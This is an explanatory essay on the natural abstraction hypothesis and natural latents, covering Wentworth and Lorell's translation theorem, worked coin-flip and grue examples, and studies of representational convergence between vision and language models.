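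In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth argues that the exact positions of a tree's molecules have no predictable effect on anything far away, because noise in between wipes out the signal. A much shorter summary of the tree captures what does matter at a distance. Wentworth counts a concept as natural if it provides such a summary and doesn't depend much on what counts as far away. A network with limited capacity can use these summaries to predict distant things without tracking every detail. That would explain why several kinds of network trained without labels have a single neuron or direction that responds to trees.

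*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) separates several claims within the hypothesis. One is that most learners acquire subsets of the same abstractions. Another is that these abstractions are roughly discrete, so learners might track a gear's temperature and its rotation speed but not arbitrary mixtures of the two. A third is that general-purpose learners can acquire any of them when needed, as someone who has never seen snow can learn "snow" from a few examples. A fourth is that both people and machine learning models are among these learners. If all of these claims were true, a list of candidate concepts could be short and still include nearly everything.

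### Mediation and redundancy

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) formalize part of the hypothesis. They point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word. Someone who labels ten photographs to teach a computer a concept hopes that the computer has already narrowed down the possible concepts in the same way.

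A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Suppose the observations have two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as two regions of a photograph. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

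In a gas at equilibrium, for example, a thermometer reads the same temperature in every region. Once you know the temperature, measuring the molecules in one region tells you almost nothing more about those in a distant one.

Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only one part.

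Coin flips are an example of how these errors trade off. Suppose a coin's bias is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and someone flips it 1,000 times. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500. For a nearly fair coin, the fraction of heads in either half is typically within about two percentage points of the true bias. X₁ and X₂ share about 3.4 bits of information, all of it due to the bias.

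| Latent | Redundancy error | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact bias | infinite | 0 bits |
| Bias rounded to the nearest tenth | 0.46 bits | 0.56 bits |
| Whether the first half was mostly heads | 0.08 bits | 2.5 bits |

The exact bias mediates perfectly, but no finite number of flips can determine it. You can nearly always tell from either half whether the coin lands mostly heads, but that leaves out most of what the halves have in common, since a coin that lands heads 55% of the time is very different from one that lands heads 95% of the time. The rounded bias is a compromise. With more flips, the two halves would give the same rounded value more often, but they would also share more of the detail that rounding discards.

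### What the translation theorem guarantees

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents. Both latents mediate between X₁ and X₂. The theorem gives the condition under which Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever mediating latent Bob uses: hers must be natural. In the exact case, the proof that this is enough takes three steps:

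1. Alice's latent is redundant, so she can compute it from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two results always match.
2. Bob's latent mediates, so once it is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent. The two results are then independent too.
3. Two independent quantities can match every time only if neither varies. Fixing Bob's latent therefore fixes Alice's.

The guarantee also requires redundancy. Bob could use X₁ itself as a latent, because X₁ trivially accounts for everything it shares with X₂. If Alice cannot compute her latent from X₁, the guarantee then fails. The same argument applies to X₂.

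The guarantee is only that Alice's latent can be computed from Bob's, not the reverse. For example, if Alice uses the rounded bias and Bob uses the exact bias, she can get her latent by rounding his, but he cannot recover his from hers. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

The theorem also tolerates small errors. With two parts, the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains once Bob's is known is at most

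(mediation error of Bob's latent) + 2 × (redundancy error of Alice's latent).

For "mostly heads" and the exact bias, this gives 0 + 2 × 0.08 = 0.16 bits. Wentworth and Lorell work through a similar case with two batches of 1,000 flips, where the redundancy error is 0.058 bits and the bound is about 0.12 bits. The bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, so they recommend treating many rolls of a die as two large groups instead of a thousand separate observations. The theorem allows for error only in mediation and redundancy, and still assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about the two parts.

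### What a complete list would need

If Alice is the labeler and Bob is the pretrained model, the theorem seems to promise that the labeler's concept is somewhere in the model. For a listing method to be sure of including the intended concept by this route, however, three things must be true:

- The intended concept is natural.
- The pretrained model has learned it.
- The listing method can read it out of the model.

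The theorem supplies none of these. It starts from a latent that is already natural. It applies to a pretrained model only if the model's latents mediate between the parts and the model's predictions about them match the labeler's. Nobody seems to have shown this for CLIP, whose training did not involve predicting one part of a picture from another. Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that some function turns the model's latents into the labeler's concept, and that function may be far too complicated for a linear head.

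### Is the intended concept natural?

The answer depends on how we divide the observations. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the left and right halves of each tank photograph. Sunshine affects the brightness and shadows in both halves, so either half reveals it. The tank may be entirely in one half, so "tank" fails the redundancy condition. With this division, the theory favors sunshine, which is the wrong concept. If X₁ is the turret and X₂ is the tracks, "tank" comes much closer to meeting the condition.

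Chan and colleagues consider this dependence a gap in the theory. In their example, two particles are always on the same side of zero, so one can infer the side from either particle's position. A physicist could equally well describe the pair by its center of mass and the distance between the particles, and then knowing one number would not help to infer the other. Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which gives the world a strongly preferred division into neighboring regions. Chan and colleagues were not convinced, because physicists often find the center of mass a reasonable description. The 2025 theorem does not settle the disagreement, because it assumes that the agents have already agreed on a division.

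Some concepts are natural only in part. Suppose someone sorts photographs of people by whether they are at least 21, the legal age for buying alcohol in the United States. Faces and hands both show age, so either usually reveals whether a person is at least 21. But among people who are at least 21, a wrinkled face still predicts wrinkled hands. Like "mostly heads", "at least 21" is therefore easy to recover from either part but a poor mediator. Age itself is much closer to a natural latent.

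The three-step proof uses only the redundancy of Alice's latent, so a model that represents age well largely determines who is over 21, and about as well who is over 20 or over 23. Nothing in a face makes 21 special, so a list of natural concepts would contain "age" but not the cutoff, which would have to come from the labels or from someone who knows the law. Ten labeled examples will rarely include enough people near the cutoff to determine it.

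A tax class may not have an underlying quantity like age. British value-added tax applies to chocolate-covered biscuits but not to chocolate-covered cakes, and in 1991 a tribunal ruled that Jaffa Cakes were cakes. Nothing about training only on photographs would lead a model to group foods this way. The class could still be close to natural for other observations, such as a shop's receipts and its tax return, because either one may reveal the class. A model trained on text about tax law might therefore have a concept that a vision model would lack.

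A harder case is "grue", a concept the philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced in the 1950s. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. If the date is still in the future, every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue, so no label collected so far can distinguish the two concepts.

Whether natural latents exclude grue depends on what the observations record. Let X₁ and X₂ be two patches of the same object. Suppose half of all objects are green and half are blue, and people examine half of each color before the date.

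| What each patch shows | Natural latent | "Green" or "blue" alone | "Grue" or "not grue" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | color | natural | fails redundancy by 1 bit |
| Color and whether the date has passed | color and date together | fails mediation by 1 bit | fails mediation by 1 bit |

If the patches show only color, neither patch reveals whether the object is grue, and the theory rules grue out. If each patch also has a time stamp, the patches share two bits of information. The pair "color and date" contains the same information as the pair "grue and date", because anyone who knows one pair can work out the other. The conditions don't determine how to divide those two bits into separate concepts. Chan and colleagues made the same criticism in general terms, writing that the mathematics defines all the redundant information at once and does not pick out individual abstractions within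 it.

Some real labels follow a rule like grue. In 2017, American guidelines lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. Doctors who followed the guidelines of the time would have labeled a patient with a reading of 135/85 "hypertension" after the change but not before it. Someone who wants to reproduce those labels means a concept that depends on the date, and a list of natural concepts could easily omit it.

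### Has the pretrained model learned it?

Wentworth and Lorell show that a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts and the largest that is redundant across them. They suggest that systems with limited bandwidth will tend to represent it because it is small, and that systems that must not depend on any single input will tend to do so because it is redundant. These are intuitive arguments. In 2023, Chan and colleagues pointed out that no theorem showed that different learners converge on the same abstractions. The 2025 theorem is about translation between learners, not what training produces, so support for convergence has to come from experiments.

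Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. Under this hypothesis, the internal representations of neural networks grow more alike as the networks become more capable, even between image and text models, because all of them approach the same statistical model of reality. The original measurements seemed to show this convergence in both the overall arrangement of the embeddings and their local neighborhoods.

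In February 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that much of the apparent trend came from the size of the models. When embeddings have many numbers and the sample is small, several standard measures give high similarity scores even for unrelated embeddings. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models get more chances to match by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between images and texts many times, recomputed the best match each time, and took the score that only 5% of shuffles exceeded as the threshold τ. The corrected score is

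(observed score − τ) / (maximum score − τ),

or zero if the observed score is below τ. If the maximum is 1, a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. The table shows how strongly a language model's similarity to the vision models correlated with its capability.

| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
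|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | pattern of similarities among all inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | shape of the whole arrangement | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors | which inputs are closest to each other | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The global trend largely disappeared, but the agreement about neighbors remained. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, in which models converge on which inputs are neighbors but not on the distances between them.

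*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that this comparison changed both the scale and the kind of information used. The local measure depended only on which inputs are related, while the global ones also depended on numerical distances or similarities. The paper introduces a global measure that ignores the numerical distances and scores the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. After the same correction, all 204 pairs of models shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally rose with capability.

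They then gave a shared link less weight when the models disagreed about its length. The last two columns show how much of the original agreement remained on average.

| Strictness (smaller is stricter) | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Local agreement left | Global agreement left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

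Some decline is inevitable, because the stricter tests penalize any mismatch more heavily. But the tendency for more capable models to agree more also flattened, which is more informative. You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, at both local and global scales, but much less on the distances between them.

The global half of that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbor, so at least half of its links are local. That may help explain why the tree scores and neighbor scores were so closely correlated (0.968) across the 204 pairs. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one kind of global structure. Both studies support real convergence in neighborhoods, but mostly among models several years older than today's best.

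Overlap between two models' neighborhoods is weak evidence that either model has any particular concept. The local scores average over 1,024 inputs, each with ten neighbors. If a concept matters for only five of those inputs, misplacing all five would typically lower the overlap by only about one percentage point. Linear heads and sparse autoencoders also use directions in an embedding, and two models can place the same pictures close together without both having a direction for a given property.

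Even perfect agreement between models would not show that the list is complete, because models trained on similar data can have the same gaps. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work attributes convergence partly to shared training data. For example, internet captions rarely mention what every viewer can see, so models trained on them could miss the same details and still agree closely.

Suppose each of eight models lacks 10% of the concepts that labelers use. If the gaps were independent, the chance that all eight lacked a given concept would be one in a hundred million. But if half of each model's gaps come from omissions in data they all share, all eight lack about 5% of the concepts, and adding more models trained on the same data will not reduce that figure. The shared gaps would not show up in the agreement scores, because models with the same gap arrange the affected pictures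 in the same way.

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues more broadly that learners converge because they resemble one another, not because the world favors certain concepts. A system with a black-and-white camera will not learn "blue", and a person who has never encountered a laptop will not have the concept of one. Goals also affect which concepts a system learns. In the post's example, two systems can change the color of each square in a six-by-six grid. One earns points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half, and the other for white squares around the edge and black squares in the middle. If both need short programs, the post predicts that the first will learn "top half" and the second "outer rim", although they see the same grid.

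A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that learners need similar environments, but capable ones can overcome differences in their senses, as people did when they learned to use infrared and radio waves. The reply added that a general-purpose system needs nearly all the natural abstractions in its environment, whatever its goals, while a narrower or less capable one uses only some of them. If general-purpose systems with different goals widely failed to converge, that would count against the hypothesis.

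With this reply, the hypothesis is easier to test, but a pretrained model can lack natural concepts without contradicting it. The two systems in the grid are extremely narrow, so neither would need the other's concepts. CLIP is more general, but training it to match pictures to text still rewards some distinctions much more than others. Someone using CLIP to list candidate concepts would need to know which natural abstractions it had learned, and they could not work that out from the hypothesis.

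### Can the listing method read it out?

A model can contain a concept in a form that nobody can use. *Alignment By Default* gives the example of a simulation that tracks every molecule in a forest. The simulation contains all the information about the trees, but no simple part of it corresponds to "tree". Chan and colleagues give a more extreme example from cryptography. Some functions scramble data in a way that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though the scrambled version contains all the information in the original.

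Wentworth agreed that the theory needed to address how learners encode abstractions. The 2025 theorem still measures only information, so it does not distinguish a concept with its own direction in the embedding from one that would take centuries of computing to extract. The example of trees suggests that networks often represent common concepts simply, but the theorem does not imply this.

A listing method also needs the natural concepts to be discrete. A gear's temperature and its rotation speed are both redundant, and so is any weighted sum of the two. If learners could settle on any of these mixtures, a complete list would be infinitely long. Chan and colleagues found no theorem that rules this out. If the underlying concepts are discrete, we might expect sparse autoencoders to find the same features every time, but their features vary with the random starting point. That variation may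 come from the autoencoders themselves, since a poor tool can return unstable features even when the model's concepts are discrete.

Even a complete and readable list would include natural concepts that compete with the intended one, such as "sunny" for the tank photographs. Wentworth discusses a more troublesome competitor, the process that produced the labels. "Whatever this person would label a tank" fits every example, including the labeler's mistakes, so with enough data it can fit better than "tank" does. Wentworth was writing about training an AI on data about what people want, in the hope that the data would be good enough to point to human values but too noisy for the system to learn how people had collected it. Wentworth doubted that any dataset could meet both requirements, and put the chance of success at 10% to 20%, assuming the system already represented human values simply.
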